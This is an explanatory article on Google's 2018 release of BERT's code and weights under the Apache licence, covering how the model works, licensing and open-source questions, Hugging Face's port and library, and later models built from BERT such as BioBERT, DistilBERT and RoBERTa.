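# Google's 2018 open release of BERT's code and weights

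## What did Google release in 2018, and on what terms?

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Jacob Devlin, Ming-Wei Chang, Kenton Lee and Kristina Toutanova of Google introduced in October 2018. It reads a passage and turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used there. Programmers use those lists to sort reviews, pick out names or find answers in documents. BERT is poor at writing text and is not a chatbot. On 31 October 2018 the researchers published the model's code on the code-sharing site GitHub, together with its weights, the numerical values set during training. They released both under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the licensed material without paying or asking permission.

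Within days of BERT's release, Hugging Face had a version for PyTorch, the main rival to Google's TensorFlow software. That port grew into the library through which developers came to share most models of this kind. In February 2019, by contrast, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its model GPT-2. Google had already described BERT's method in a paper, so the effect of releasing the weights can be separated fairly well from the effect of publishing the idea.

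### How BERT works

BERT is a transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. At every layer, self-attention updates each token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses the encoder form, in which a token can draw on the text to both sides of it. OpenAI's first GPT, from earlier the same year, was a decoder, in which a token can draw only on the text to its left.

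The first stage of training, pretraining, takes a lot of computation but needs no human labelling, because the answers are already in the text. The training program picks 15% of tokens at random. In one of the paper's examples, it picks "hairy" from the sentence "my dog is hairy". It replaces the word with a blank marker 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word 10% of the time (giving "my dog is apple"), and leaves it unchanged 10% of the time. BERT has to predict the original word in every case, and the program adjusts the weights according to the error. This method, called masked language modelling, lets BERT use the words on both sides of the one it is predicting. If the program had picked "dog", BERT could have used both "my" and "is hairy", whereas a left-to-right model could have used only "my".

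The blanks are necessary because, in a network with many layers that reads in both directions, a word could otherwise reach its own prediction through its neighbours and make the task trivial. But blanks never occur in real tasks, so a model that had learned to attend only to them would be of little use. The random and untouched words prevent this. They mean that any word might be one BERT has to predict, so it must keep a good vector for every word. The drawback is that only 15% of tokens produce a training signal at each step. Devlin and colleagues found that BERT learned slightly more slowly than a left-to-right model but scored higher almost from the start.

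Google trained BERT on a second task at the same time, next-sentence prediction. Each example contained two passages. The second passage followed the first in half of the examples and came from elsewhere in the collection in the rest. The finished model classified 97% to 98% of the pairs correctly.

Fine-tuning comes afterwards. A developer takes the pretrained weights, adds a small output layer and trains the whole network briefly on labelled examples of one task. To classify a text into $K$ categories, the developer takes BERT's final vector $C$ for a special marker at the start of the text and adds one new matrix $W$ with a row for each category. The probabilities are

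$$P = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^{T}),$$

where softmax turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. For finding an answer inside a paragraph, the only new parts are a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$. Each token's score as a possible starting point is the dot product of $S$ with BERT's final vector for that token: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Softmax then turns the scores of all the tokens into probabilities, and $E$ does the same for the end. In the larger BERT, $S$ and $E$ together come to 2,048 new numbers. The other 340 million arrive already trained, so a few thousand labelled examples can be enough.

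The final conference version of *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2019) reported the best scores yet on eleven language tasks. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the larger BERT model scored 80.5, compared with 72.8 for GPT.

BERT's best-known result is an F1 score of 93.2 on the hidden test set of SQuAD v1.1, a test in which a system must mark the answer to a question within a Wikipedia paragraph. F1 measures overlap with the reference answers. An ensemble of seven systems achieved that score, while a single BERT scored 91.8. Both had extra training on another set of questions, TriviaQA. The single model narrowly beat the best earlier ensemble, which scored 91.7, and the human score of 91.2. Nobody could rebuild the exact seven-system ensemble from the download, because its systems started from different pretraining runs and Google published one set of weights per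 variant.

In the paper, the researchers trained versions of the smaller BERT on identical data and compared them on SQuAD's development set, the portion with public answers. The full version scored 88.5. Removing next-sentence prediction lowered the score to 87.9, and also restricting the model to reading from left to right lowered it to 77.8. Most of the improvement on this task therefore came from reading in both directions, an idea that was public before any code was released.

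### What the package held and what it lacked

| Date in 2018 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 October | First version of the paper, with a promise of code before the end of the month |
| 31 October | Code and English-language weights |
| 2 November | Announcement on Google's research blog |
| 3 November | A multilingual model for 102 languages and a separate Chinese model |
| 23 November | An improved multilingual model for 104 languages, adding Thai and Mongolian and preserving capitals and accents |

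The English models came in two sizes. BERT-Base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters (weights), which the researchers chose to match GPT's size, and BERT-Large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters. Each size came in an "uncased" version, which uses lowercase text without accents, and a "cased" version for tasks where capitals matter, such as finding names. Each download contained a checkpoint (the weight files), a vocabulary of roughly 30,000 word pieces, and a configuration file with settings such as the number of layers.

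Google released working TensorFlow programs with the weights. They included code to reproduce the paper's main fine-tuning experiments, extract BERT's vectors for use in other systems, prepare new text, and pretrain a model from scratch. A newcomer could fine-tune BERT-Base to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, using 3,600 sentence pairs, in a few minutes on most graphics processors (GPUs).

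Everything missing from the release concerned pretraining, so outsiders could follow Google's method but not repeat its exact training run. Google did not release the processed training text, which consisted of 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words of BookCorpus, a collection of books. Anyone could download a newer edition of Wikipedia, but BookCorpus's collectors no longer offered it for download. As a partial substitute, the team suggested a collection of public-domain books a quarter the size of BookCorpus. Google also left out the program that had prepared the paper's data, which was written in C++ with "some additional complexity", and instead released a simpler one that followed the paper's description. It did not publish the code used to learn the vocabulary, because that code depended on the company's internal libraries.

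### What training cost

Google pretrained BERT-Base on 4 Cloud TPUs and BERT-Large on 16, for four days each, or 384 and 1,536 TPU-hours. A Cloud TPU is a unit of four chips that Google designed for neural networks and rents out by the hour. Starting from the published weights, a developer could match any fine-tuning result in the paper in at most one hour on a single TPU, or a few hours on a GPU. Fine-tuning a strong SQuAD system took about 30 minutes.

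The $500 figure often quoted for BERT was the team's estimate of what outsiders would pay to pretrain BERT-Base themselves on one "preemptible" TPU, a cheaper kind that Google may take back at short notice. The estimate assumed a run of about two weeks at October 2018 prices. At least one widely read account mistakenly gives $500 as the cost of Google's own four-day run. The mistake is understandable, since 14 days on one TPU is about as much computing as four days on four. But the figure leaves out BERT-Large, which used four times as much computing as BERT-Base and would have cost something like $2,300 at the same preemptible rate.

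Neither number includes the earlier experiments. Devlin and Chang (2018), in *Open Sourcing BERT*, wrote that Cloud TPUs had let them "quickly experiment, debug, and tweak" their models, and a newcomer with only the paper would have had to repeat some of that work. Still, $500 is not a large sum for a university laboratory, so at least for BERT-Base, the download probably saved people more in time, data preparation and uncertainty than in money.

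### Why Google published it

Releasing weights was already normal in this field. ELMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, had come with downloadable weights earlier in 2018. So had ULMFiT, by Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder, which helped to popularise fine-tuning. OpenAI had released the code and weights of the first GPT under the permissive MIT licence, and Google had published an implementation of the transformer in its tensor2tensor library. Devlin and Chang said that BERT built on ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT.

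Google's stated reason was a shortage of labelled data. Most language tasks have only a few thousand to a few hundred thousand labelled examples, while neural networks improve with millions. Pretraining on unlabelled text narrows that gap. Google wrote that with the release, "anyone in the world" could train a leading question-answering system. It included pretraining code but expected most researchers would never need it.

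The announcement also advertised Google's hardware. Devlin and Chang called Cloud TPUs the missing piece that had made BERT work so well, and they pointed readers to a notebook on Colab, Google's service for running code in a browser, where a TPU was then free to use. One can reasonably infer that Google hoped to win cloud customers, though Devlin and Chang did not say so. Some evidence points the other way, since the code also ran on ordinary processors and GPUs, and the team directed users to the PyTorch port, which drew people away from Google's own software.

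Beldiman (2026) offers a more general commercial explanation in *From Software to Models*, which is that companies release models openly to benefit from the improvements and network effects that a community of users produces. Beldiman writes about recent generative models, and nothing Google said in 2018 shows that it released BERT for this reason.

### What the Apache licence allows

Under the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), each contributor gives every recipient a free, worldwide and irrevocable copyright licence to copy the work, modify it, distribute it and license it to others. The licence doesn't restrict the purpose of use, so a bank, an army or a direct competitor of Google has the same permission as a student. Recipients don't have to publish their changes, so a company could fine-tune BERT, keep the result secret and charge for access to it.

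The duties begin when someone distributes the work or a version of it. That person must include a copy of the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing copyright, patent and attribution notices. They may put their own terms on their modifications. The licence gives no right to Google's trademarks, and Google provides the work without any warranty, including any warranty that it doesn't infringe other people's rights. Users therefore bore any legal risk from the books in BERT's training data.

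Under a separate clause, each contributor licenses any of its patents that its own contribution necessarily infringes, so Google could not release the code and later demand patent fees for running it. A user who sues anyone, claiming that the licensed work infringes a patent, loses the patent licence for that work on the day of filing but keeps the copyright licence.

Google set stricter terms for Gemma, the family of text-generating models whose weights it began publishing in February 2024, than for BERT. The *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still govern the versions before Gemma 4, ban certain uses and require anyone who passes the model on to impose the same bans. The terms also cover models trained on Gemma's output to imitate it. If a user breaks the terms, Google may end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise",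 though it is unclear how it could restrict a copy stored on someone else's computer.

On 2 April 2026 Google returned to the license it had used for BERT, releasing Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. In *Gemma 4* (2026), a post on its open-source blog, Google said that developers would no longer have to navigate "prescriptive terms of service". Its launch announcement, also titled *Gemma 4*, attributed the change to user feedback. By then Apache was the most common license. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found it on 223 of the top 500 models.

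### Whether a software licence fits weights

The Apache license defines what it covers as a "work of authorship" and the licensor as the copyright owner or someone acting for the owner. BERT's code fits that description, but its weights may not, because an automatic procedure produced them and American copyright requires a human author. There is no settled precedent on whether weights can be copyrighted. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that they largely cannot, which leaves it unclear whether there is anything to license.

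Lawyers who work with these licences disagree about whether they suit model weights. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* quotes Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, who regards a file of weights as "basically data" and thinks a copyright licence leaves recipients unsure of their rights. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) likewise recommends open-data licences for weights. But Richard Fontana of the software company Red Hat considers Apache 2.0 a good licence for models, partly because people understand it. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, an alternative that covers copyright, patents, database rights and trade secrets in one document.

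If Google has no copyright in BERT's weights, people may copy and change them anyway, and Google loses only its power to insist on the notices. The uncertainty does far more to weaken terms that try to restrict users, such as Gemma's old ones. Henderson and Lemley point out that, when they wrote, no model creator had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce such terms. The remaining risk for BERT users is some other right that the Apache license does not mention. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI Models Weights Protected Databases* (2024) raises one possibility, the protection that European law gives to the makers of databases. Google would have a weak case for invoking it after inviting the world to use the files.

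### Whether BERT was open source

Devlin and Chang said they had "open sourced" BERT, and few people in 2018 would have objected to the term. In 2024, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, set a stricter test for AI. To meet it, developers must provide the weights on open terms, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

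BERT meets the definition's requirement for weights and comes close on data. The definition allows for data that a developer cannot share, so the loss of BookCorpus does not by itself disqualify BERT. But it also requires a complete description of the data, including how the developer processed and filtered the text, and Google's was brief. The paper names both sources, gives their sizes and explains that the team kept Wikipedia's running text and dropped lists, tables and headers. BERT fails more clearly on code, because the definition requires the code actually used, and Google held back both the original data program and the one that learned the vocabulary. A defender could answer that the replacement data program did the same job and that the download included the finished vocabulary. That is a fair point about the release's usefulness, but the definition still requires the original code.

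"Open weights" is therefore the more accurate label for BERT, and many other models also fall short of open source. In 2026 the G7 countries' digital ministers, who noted that the meaning of open-source AI "remains contested", proposed a scale of openness with four levels. TechTarget reports that Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models that May and found 40 that were not closed, none of which reached either of the two open-source levels.

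## How did the release become shared infrastructure?

In November 2018 anyone could download BERT-Large, but most researchers could not fine-tune it properly on their own machines. Google had run its fine-tuning experiments on a Cloud TPU with 64 GB of memory. A good graphics card of the time had 12 to 16 GB, and Google's code could train on only one card at a time. The code also required TensorFlow, which was inconvenient for PyTorch users.

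### Why BERT-Large did not fit

In Google's published measurements, a 12 GB Titan X card could train BERT-Large on six examples at once if each was 128 tokens long, but on only one at 320 tokens. It could not process any at 384 tokens, the length Google used for SQuAD. The same card could train BERT-Base, which has a third of the weights, on 12 examples of that length.

Much of the memory was gone before the card had read any text. Each of BERT-Large's 340 million weights takes 4 bytes, which comes to about 1.4 GB. Training also needs a gradient for every weight, a number that indicates which way to change it and how strongly. Adam, the method that makes the changes, keeps two more numbers per weight: a running average of past gradients and another of their squares. The total is

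$$340\ \text{million} \times 4\ \text{bytes} \times (1 + 1 + 2) \approx 5.4\ \text{GB}.$$

The rest of the card's memory holds the activations, the intermediate results that the software keeps until it has computed the gradients. Their size grows with the number and length of the examples, and the self-attention scores grow with the square of the length. Each of BERT-Large's 24 layers runs self-attention 16 times in parallel, so one 384-token example produces about 57 million scores. One copy of those scores takes 226 MB, and the other activations take up additional memory.

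Shorter examples did fit, but only in small batches (a batch is the set of examples the model processes before each update to its weights). Google's SQuAD recipe for BERT-Large used batches of 24, and the team warned that batches small enough for a 12 GB card would harm accuracy whatever the other settings. The team was working on remedies, but the released code did not include them.

### The PyTorch port

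On 5 November, five days after the release, Google told BERT's users that researchers at Hugging Face, a language software start-up, had made a PyTorch version. Google had no part in writing or maintaining it and referred all questions to its developers.

The port had to copy Google's calculation exactly, because trained weights are useful only with the calculation used to train them. If one layer rescales its numbers slightly differently, every later layer receives input unlike what it was trained on. Hugging Face rewrote the TensorFlow code operation by operation. According to *PyTorch Pretrained Bert*, the package's manual, a conversion script then read Google's configuration file, built a PyTorch network of the same shape, copied in the weights from the checkpoint and saved the result. Users who converted a checkpoint themselves had to do so only once, and needed TensorFlow only for that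 step.

To check the copy, the developers ran the same text through both versions and compared the hidden states, the vectors each layer outputs. The standard deviation between them was 1.5e-7 to 9e-7, less than one part in a million for values around 1. Rounding alone could explain a difference that small, because computers store such values to about seven significant digits.

The port also included several ways around the memory problem. One was gradient accumulation. The gradient for a batch of 24 is the average of the gradients for its examples,

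$$g = \frac{1}{24}\sum_{i=1}^{24} g_i,$$

and the software can add up that sum in portions. It processes 12 examples, keeps their gradients, processes the other 12, and only then changes the weights. The update is the same as for a full batch of 24, but the card holds the activations of only half the examples at any moment. This is no help when a single example is too big, so the port could also keep Adam's two averages in the computer's main memory, which frees about 2.7 GB on the card. The main processor then performs the update. That costs little time, because calculating the gradients is usually the slow part.

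On newer cards, users could switch to 16-bit training, which stores numbers in 2 bytes and lets roughly twice as many examples fit in memory. Very small gradients can round to zero in this format, so the program multiplies the error by a constant (128 by default) before it calculates the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same constant.

The port fine-tuned BERT-Large on SQuAD in 18 hours on a server with four K80 cards, which its developers already called "pretty old", and reached an F1 score of 91.0 on the development set. The run used all four cards with gradient accumulation and kept the optimizer's averages in main memory. A separate 16-bit run scored 91.2. Google's recipe scored 90.5 to 91.0 in about half an hour on a TPU, so the port was about 36 times slower in this test but just as accurate. A laboratory could also run the port on cards it already had.

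### Loading a model in one line

To use Google's package, a user downloaded a zip file, unpacked it, and told each program where to find the weights, vocabulary and configuration. Users of a cased model also had to turn off lowercasing. The port replaced most of these steps with one call, `from_pretrained('bert-base-uncased')`.

The program looks up the name in a built-in list to find the web address of the matching files, which Hugging Face kept on Amazon's storage service. It downloads the files to a cache folder on the user's computer, unless they are already there. It then reads the configuration, builds a network with 12 layers and fills in the weights. Giving the same instruction to the tokenizer, which splits text into word pieces, fetches the vocabulary that Google used in training.

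The vocabulary must match the model's weights because BERT receives only numbers. The tokenizer splits "puppeteer" into "puppet" and "eer" and replaces each piece with its position in the vocabulary. With a different vocabulary, those positions would point to the vectors of unrelated words, and the program could return nonsense without any error message. Using one name for both made that mistake much less likely, though in the early version users of cased models still had to turn off lowercasing themselves.

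Someone who knew Python but had never used TensorFlow could now get BERT working within minutes, and could try another model by changing the name in quotation marks. Montalvo-Leroux, in *PyTorch × Transformers Journey*, credits the package with shifting the research community towards PyTorch. PyTorch runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it, so a researcher can stop halfway and inspect the numbers, while TensorFlow at the time first built the whole calculation into a fixed graph. But Montalvo-Leroux is an engineer at Hugging Face, and the port may have done well because researchers already preferred PyTorch.

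### From one model to a library

The package soon included models besides BERT. A later edition of its manual, *PyTorch Pretrained BERT*, also covers OpenAI's GPT, the smallest GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, Google and Carnegie Mellon University's model for long texts. In 2019 Hugging Face renamed the package pytorch-transformers and then Transformers. Synced (2019) reported that by early October it held more than 30 pretrained models of eight designs and worked with TensorFlow 2.0 as well as PyTorch. The next month, a year after Google released BERT in TensorFlow, TensorFlow's official blog published a tutorial on the start-up's library, TensorFlow's *Hugging Face* (2019).

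The library's design made this expansion manageable. *Transformers* (Wolf, Debut and colleagues, 2019) divides every model into three parts. A tokenizer turns text into numbers, a transformer turns those numbers into vectors, and a head, such as the small output layer added to BERT for fine-tuning, turns the vectors into an answer. A user can keep the transformer and change the head to suit a new task, or try a different transformer on the same task. Behind the shared interface, the code for each design stays close to the original and usually sits in a single file, so a researcher can read it from top to bottom and alter it.

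Hugging Face also let other people add models. To publish one on its Model Hub, a user opened an account, bundled the three parts with a command-line program and uploaded the bundle. The Hub gave the model a name and a page, and anyone could then load it in two lines of code. By mid-2020 the Hub held 2,097 user models. Google's release had saved users from pretraining a model, and the Hub could also save them from fine-tuning one. Wolf and colleagues give the example of Plotly, a company that makes data dashboards and wanted to summarise documents automatically. Its staff found a summarisation model on the Hub that somebody had already fine-tuned, and used it without any further training.

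Hugging Face built its Transformers library mostly from existing ideas. Wolf and colleagues say that its structure drew on Google's tensor2tensor and BERT's original code, and that the idea of caching pretrained models came from AllenNLP, a research library from the Allen Institute for AI. Google already ran TensorFlow Hub, a collection of downloadable models, and added BERT to it in February 2019. PyTorch had Torch Hub. Each hub served one framework, whereas a model saved from Transformers in PyTorch could be reopened in TensorFlow, and vice versa. By 2020, more than 400 people outside the company had contributed code, and several established language libraries, including spaCy and AllenNLP itself, had begun to use Transformers within their own tools.

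### The library and the Hub in 2025 and 2026

Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025), which announced the library's fifth version, compares December 2025 with November 2020, when version 4 was released. Daily installations rose from 20,000 to more than 3 million, and the number of model designs rose from 40 to over 400. Compatible checkpoints on the Hub increased from roughly 1,000 to more than 750,000. The starting figure for checkpoints is doubtful, since Wolf and colleagues had counted twice as many several months earlier. Measured from their count, the growth is about 360-fold instead of 750-fold. The installation figure also overstates the number of people using the library, because automated systems reinstall it repeatedly.

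Both the library and the Hub kept growing in 2026. Hugging Face's *Transformers* documentation reports over a million compatible checkpoints, and by December the *Hub documentation* reported more than 3 million models and a million datasets. So roughly a third of the Hub's models are made for the library that started it, and the rest rely on other software. AI World, which began tracking the Hub in March 2022, found that the first million models took over 1,000 days to accumulate and the second million took 335.

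By August 2026, about 86% of these models had been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to theCUBE Research. The Hub hosts millions of models, but it matters mainly because people expect to find the few important ones there. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes it as the main global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. The Hub has also become a source of evidence. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models, takes its primary data from the Hub's download counts and its records of which models derive from which.

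Version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers library dropped support for TensorFlow and Flax, another Google-backed framework, leaving PyTorch as the only framework the library runs on. Hugging Face said, however, that it was working with partners to keep its models compatible with JAX, the software beneath Flax. The final version came out on 26 January 2026, according to the *Transformers v5 release notes* (2026). The notes also list the removal of a setting called `PYTORCH_PRETRAINED_BERT_CACHE`, left over from the package's first name. The project began by moving Google's weights out of TensorFlow for PyTorch users. Anyone who now wants to run BERT in TensorFlow has to keep an old version of the library or find other software.

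Other programs have come to depend on the library's model code. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models at high speed, can take a model's definition from Transformers, so a design added there also becomes available in them. This saves much duplicated work but gives one company considerable influence over how others define models. One reader complained under the version 5 announcement that it was "just pure control" and that researchers would prefer plain PyTorch code.

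### How much was owed to Google

The first version of the port would have been useless without Google's weights. It had no pretraining program, because the developers had put off converting Google's until PyTorch supported TPUs. They could have written the same network from the paper alone, but it would have been untrained, and they would have had no original to check it against. Google's code made the rewrite quick, and the Apache licence let Hugging Face convert the files and host its own copies without asking permission.

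Google depended on Hugging Face much less. By 5 November another programmer, Sosuke Kobayashi, had independently made a version of BERT for Chainer, a third framework. Two ports were finished in under a week, so PyTorch users would surely have had BERT soon even if Hugging Face had done nothing.

It is harder to argue that somebody else would have built the library. Open weights alone were not enough, since OpenAI had released GPT's months earlier. Hugging Face had also made a separate PyTorch version of GPT, but its BERT package grew and absorbed the other models, probably because BERT's results were so much better. Google kept its BERT repository for BERT, while Hugging Face put competing companies' models behind the same few commands and then opened the collection to outsiders. Having BERT's weights did not make either step inevitable. Google's release deserves most of the credit for how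 fast a shared tool appeared, but the tool's reach beyond BERT is mostly due to Hugging Face and its contributors.

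## What did others build from BERT, and did they need the weights?

Hugging Face's library made BERT easy to load, and researchers soon began to change the model as well as use it. Some started from Google's weights, while others took only the method and trained new models from scratch. The weights mattered most to people who wanted to adapt, shrink or examine BERT, and least to large laboratories that wanted to beat it. In December 2019, *ALBERT* (Soricut and Lan, 2019) described starting from a pretrained model as the field's new paradigm.

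### Adapting BERT to medicine and science

BERT learned from Wikipedia and books, so it had seen few of the names and terms common in medical papers. To address this, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) at Korea University and the internet company Naver built *BioBERT*. They started from BERT-Base's weights "for computational efficiency" and continued pretraining on 4.5 billion words of abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical literature. Some versions also used 13.5 billion words of full articles. The team released its first version in January 2019, within three months of BERT's release.

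The extra training moved BERT from behind the best earlier systems to ahead of them at picking out the names of diseases, drugs, genes and species. Plain BERT averaged 2.01 F1 points below those systems, and the best BioBERT averaged 0.62 above them. In question answering, plain BERT already beat the earlier systems by 7.0 points and BioBERT beat them by 12.24, so more than half of that improvement came from BERT as Google had released it. When asked which bacterium causes the skin infection erythrasma, BERT marked only "Corynebacterium", while BioBERT marked the full name, "Corynebacterium minutissimum".

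Reusing the weights also meant keeping BERT's vocabulary, which splits "immunoglobulin" into seven pieces. For *SciBERT*, Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019) at the Allen Institute for AI trained four versions of the model on 1.14 million scientific papers, about as much text as Google had used. Two versions started from Google's weights and vocabulary, and the other two started from scratch with a new vocabulary that shared only 42% of its entries with the old one.

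This comparison is the closest to a direct test of how useful the weights were. Starting from Google's weights cut training time on a single TPU from seven days to five. The versions trained from scratch scored 0.60 F1 points higher on average, though their better vocabulary may explain that. Google's code was more useful to this team than the weights, since they trained all four versions with it.

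### Making BERT smaller

Hugging Face built DistilBERT by knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose the text is "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", followed by a blank. Ordinary training rewards a model only for guessing the word the author wrote. BERT's own probabilities contain more information: "day" and "life" are both likely, and "future", "story" and "world" are possible. The student learns from all of them by minimising

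$$L = -\sum_i t_i \log s_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the teacher's probability for word $i$ and $s_i$ is the student's. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, combined this with masked language modelling and a third term that pulls the student's hidden vectors into line with the teacher's.

DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, began training with every second layer copied from BERT-Base. When it started from random weights instead, its average GLUE score fell by 3.69 points, more than when any one of the three terms in its training loss was removed. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters to BERT-Base's 110 million, and it took 410 seconds to finish a test that took BERT 668.

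The often-quoted claim in the DistilBERT paper that the model keeps 97% of BERT's performance is based on average GLUE scores on the development sets, 77.0 for DistilBERT and 79.5 for BERT. The loss varied by task, and on RTE, which tests whether one passage implies another, the score dropped from 69.3 to 59.9.

Google trained its own small models from scratch instead of cutting down the original BERT. In *Well-Read Students Learn Better*, Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019) pretrained compact models on general text, then trained them to imitate a larger model. Google released 24 such models in March 2020 and wrote in *Smaller BERT Models* (2020) that it wanted to help institutions with less computing power. The eight-layer BERT-Medium scored 73.5 on GLUE's test set, and the smallest model, the two-layer BERT-Tiny, scored 64.2.

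### Search

Many search systems use a fast keyword method to find perhaps a thousand passages, then a slower method to rank them more accurately. In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019), Nogueira and Cho used BERT-Large as the slower method. They fine-tuned it to read the query together with one passage and estimate the probability that the passage was relevant.

Fine-tuning took about 30 hours on one TPU and used less than 2% of the training examples in MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries. Results were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which gives full credit when a relevant passage comes first, half when it comes second, and so on. BERT scored 35.8, compared with 28.1 for the previous leader, a relative improvement of 27%. Fine-tuning on only 100,000 examples, under 0.3% of the data, was enough to beat the previous leader.

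Nogueira and Cho could not fairly use Google's weights for a second test, though, because the test's passages came from Wikipedia, which Google had used to pretrain BERT. They had to pretrain a new BERT on only the half of Wikipedia set aside for training.

Reading every pair of texts together is accurate but slow. To find the two most similar sentences among 10,000, BERT would have to process

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} = 49{,}995{,}000$$

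pairs, which takes about 65 hours on a V100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, cut this to about five seconds by giving each sentence one vector, the average of BERT's output vectors. The model then reads each sentence once, and comparing the vectors is quick arithmetic.

BERT's vectors were bad at this without further training. Their agreement with human ratings of similarity was 54.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect, compared with 61.3 for GloVe, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector. Reimers and Gurevych ran pairs of sentences through two identical copies of BERT to get vectors $u$ and $v$. A small output layer, with weights $W$, then had to decide whether the sentences agreed, conflicted or neither:

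$$o = \mathrm{softmax}(W(u, v, |u-v|)).$$

Training on this task also adjusted BERT's own weights, so it learned to place similar sentences close together. This took less than 20 minutes with about a million labelled pairs and raised agreement to 74.9. Earlier sentence models had started from random weights, so downloading BERT's weights saved a lot of training. Sentence-BERT was faster but somewhat less accurate than a BERT that read sentences in pairs. On one benchmark, the best BERT of that kind scored 88.8 and the matching Sentence-BERT scored 86.1.

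### Training again from the recipe

For *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) at Facebook and the University of Washington rewrote BERT's pretraining in their own software and trained from scratch. They first confirmed that their copy performed about as well as the original, then changed its settings to see which mattered. They found that next-sentence prediction was unnecessary and that dropping it helped slightly. Google had found that dropping it hurt performance, possibly because Google removed the task but kept feeding the model paired passages.

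RoBERTa's main finding was that Google had stopped training BERT too early. BERT-Large had processed 256 million sequences of text (a million updates, each on 256 sequences). RoBERTa's first full-size run processed about 800 million, from much the same sources, and raised the F1 score on SQuAD's development set from 90.9 to 93.6. With ten times as much text and five times as many updates, the score reached 94.6. None of this required Google's weights. Google's data release lacked BookCorpus, but Liu and colleagues had it, as did Hugging Face's DistilBERT team.

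Google also retrained BERT-Large, this time hiding all the pieces of a word together. The original program might hide only the middle piece of "Philammon", and the visible first and last pieces made the guess too easy. According to *Smaller BERT Models*, the change raised the uncased model's SQuAD score from 91.0 to 92.8, with the data and the rest of the training unchanged.

French researchers had a stronger reason to train a model from scratch, since the best weights were for English. Google's multilingual model covered French but split its capacity among 104 languages. *CamemBERT* (Martin, Muller and colleagues, 2019) applied RoBERTa's training method to 138 GB of French web text and beat the multilingual model on all four kinds of task tested. A version trained on only 4 GB did about as well, which is encouraging for languages with less text online.

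### Studying the weights

Researchers also studied BERT itself. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 of these studies. Many used a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a property such as a word's grammatical role from BERT's vectors alone. If it succeeds, the vectors must contain that information. Researchers recovered much of a sentence's grammatical structure this way.

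A successful probe doesn't prove that BERT uses what the probe finds. In one set of experiments, BERT's predictions stayed the same after the researcher shuffled the words or removed the subject of the sentence. BERT's knowledge of the world also had gaps. It could predict that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but not that houses are bigger than people.

Other researchers altered the network itself. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) examined BERT's attention heads, the parallel copies of self-attention in each layer, and found that switching some of them off could improve results by up to 3.2%. An experiment like this needs the weights. Each team could in principle have trained its own BERT, but Rogers and colleagues note that the size of such models limits experiments with pretraining. Google's files also let teams check one another's findings on exactly the same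 network.

### How much the weights added

Four of these projects used V100 GPUs, so their training compute can be roughly compared. The table shows the number of GPUs multiplied by the days they ran. The last row assumes that RoBERTa's later updates took as long as its earlier ones.

| Model | Starting point | V100 GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Half of BERT-Base's layers | 30 |
| BioBERT, version 1.1 | BERT-Base's weights | 184 |
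| CamemBERT, base size | Random numbers | 256 |
| RoBERTa, 100,000 updates | Random numbers | About 1,000 |
| RoBERTa, 500,000 updates | Random numbers | About 5,000 |

BioBERT started from BERT's trained weights, but training it did not take much less computing than CamemBERT. Lee and colleagues used eight GPUs for 23 days, while Martin and colleagues used 256 GPUs for a day. The weights gave Lee and colleagues a good model to start from, but they still needed a lot of hardware, and they gave up on adapting BERT-Large because it was too demanding. The weights saved far more computing for Sentence-BERT, which needed minutes of training, and for anyone who wanted only a classifier.

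If Google had published the paper but sold access to BERT as an online service, customers would have uploaded labelled examples and paid for fine-tuning and for each prediction. They could still have built simple classifiers. Nogueira and Cho would have needed to pay for as many as 1,000 predictions per query. Sanh and colleagues might have bought BERT's probabilities, but they could not have copied its layers, and Reimers and Gurevych would have needed Google to offer their unusual training set-up. Most probing studies would have been impossible, because researchers could not have examined BERT's vectors and attention heads through a service that returned only answers.

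That would have been a real loss, but perhaps a short one. Facebook published RoBERTa's weights in July 2019, nine months after BERT's, and its work didn't depend on having Google's weights. If Facebook had still released them, researchers would have had a better model than BERT to adapt and probe within a year. Google's release meant that researchers didn't have to wait or rely on another company to publish its weights.

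There is less reason to think that open weights speed up the development of the most advanced models. OpenAI announced GPT-3, a much larger text-writing model, in 2020. Outside researchers first got the weights of a comparable model in 2022, when Meta shared OPT-175B. By then Google and DeepMind had built stronger models, and everybody else was held back mainly by a lack of computing power and engineering skill, which old weights would have done little to fix.

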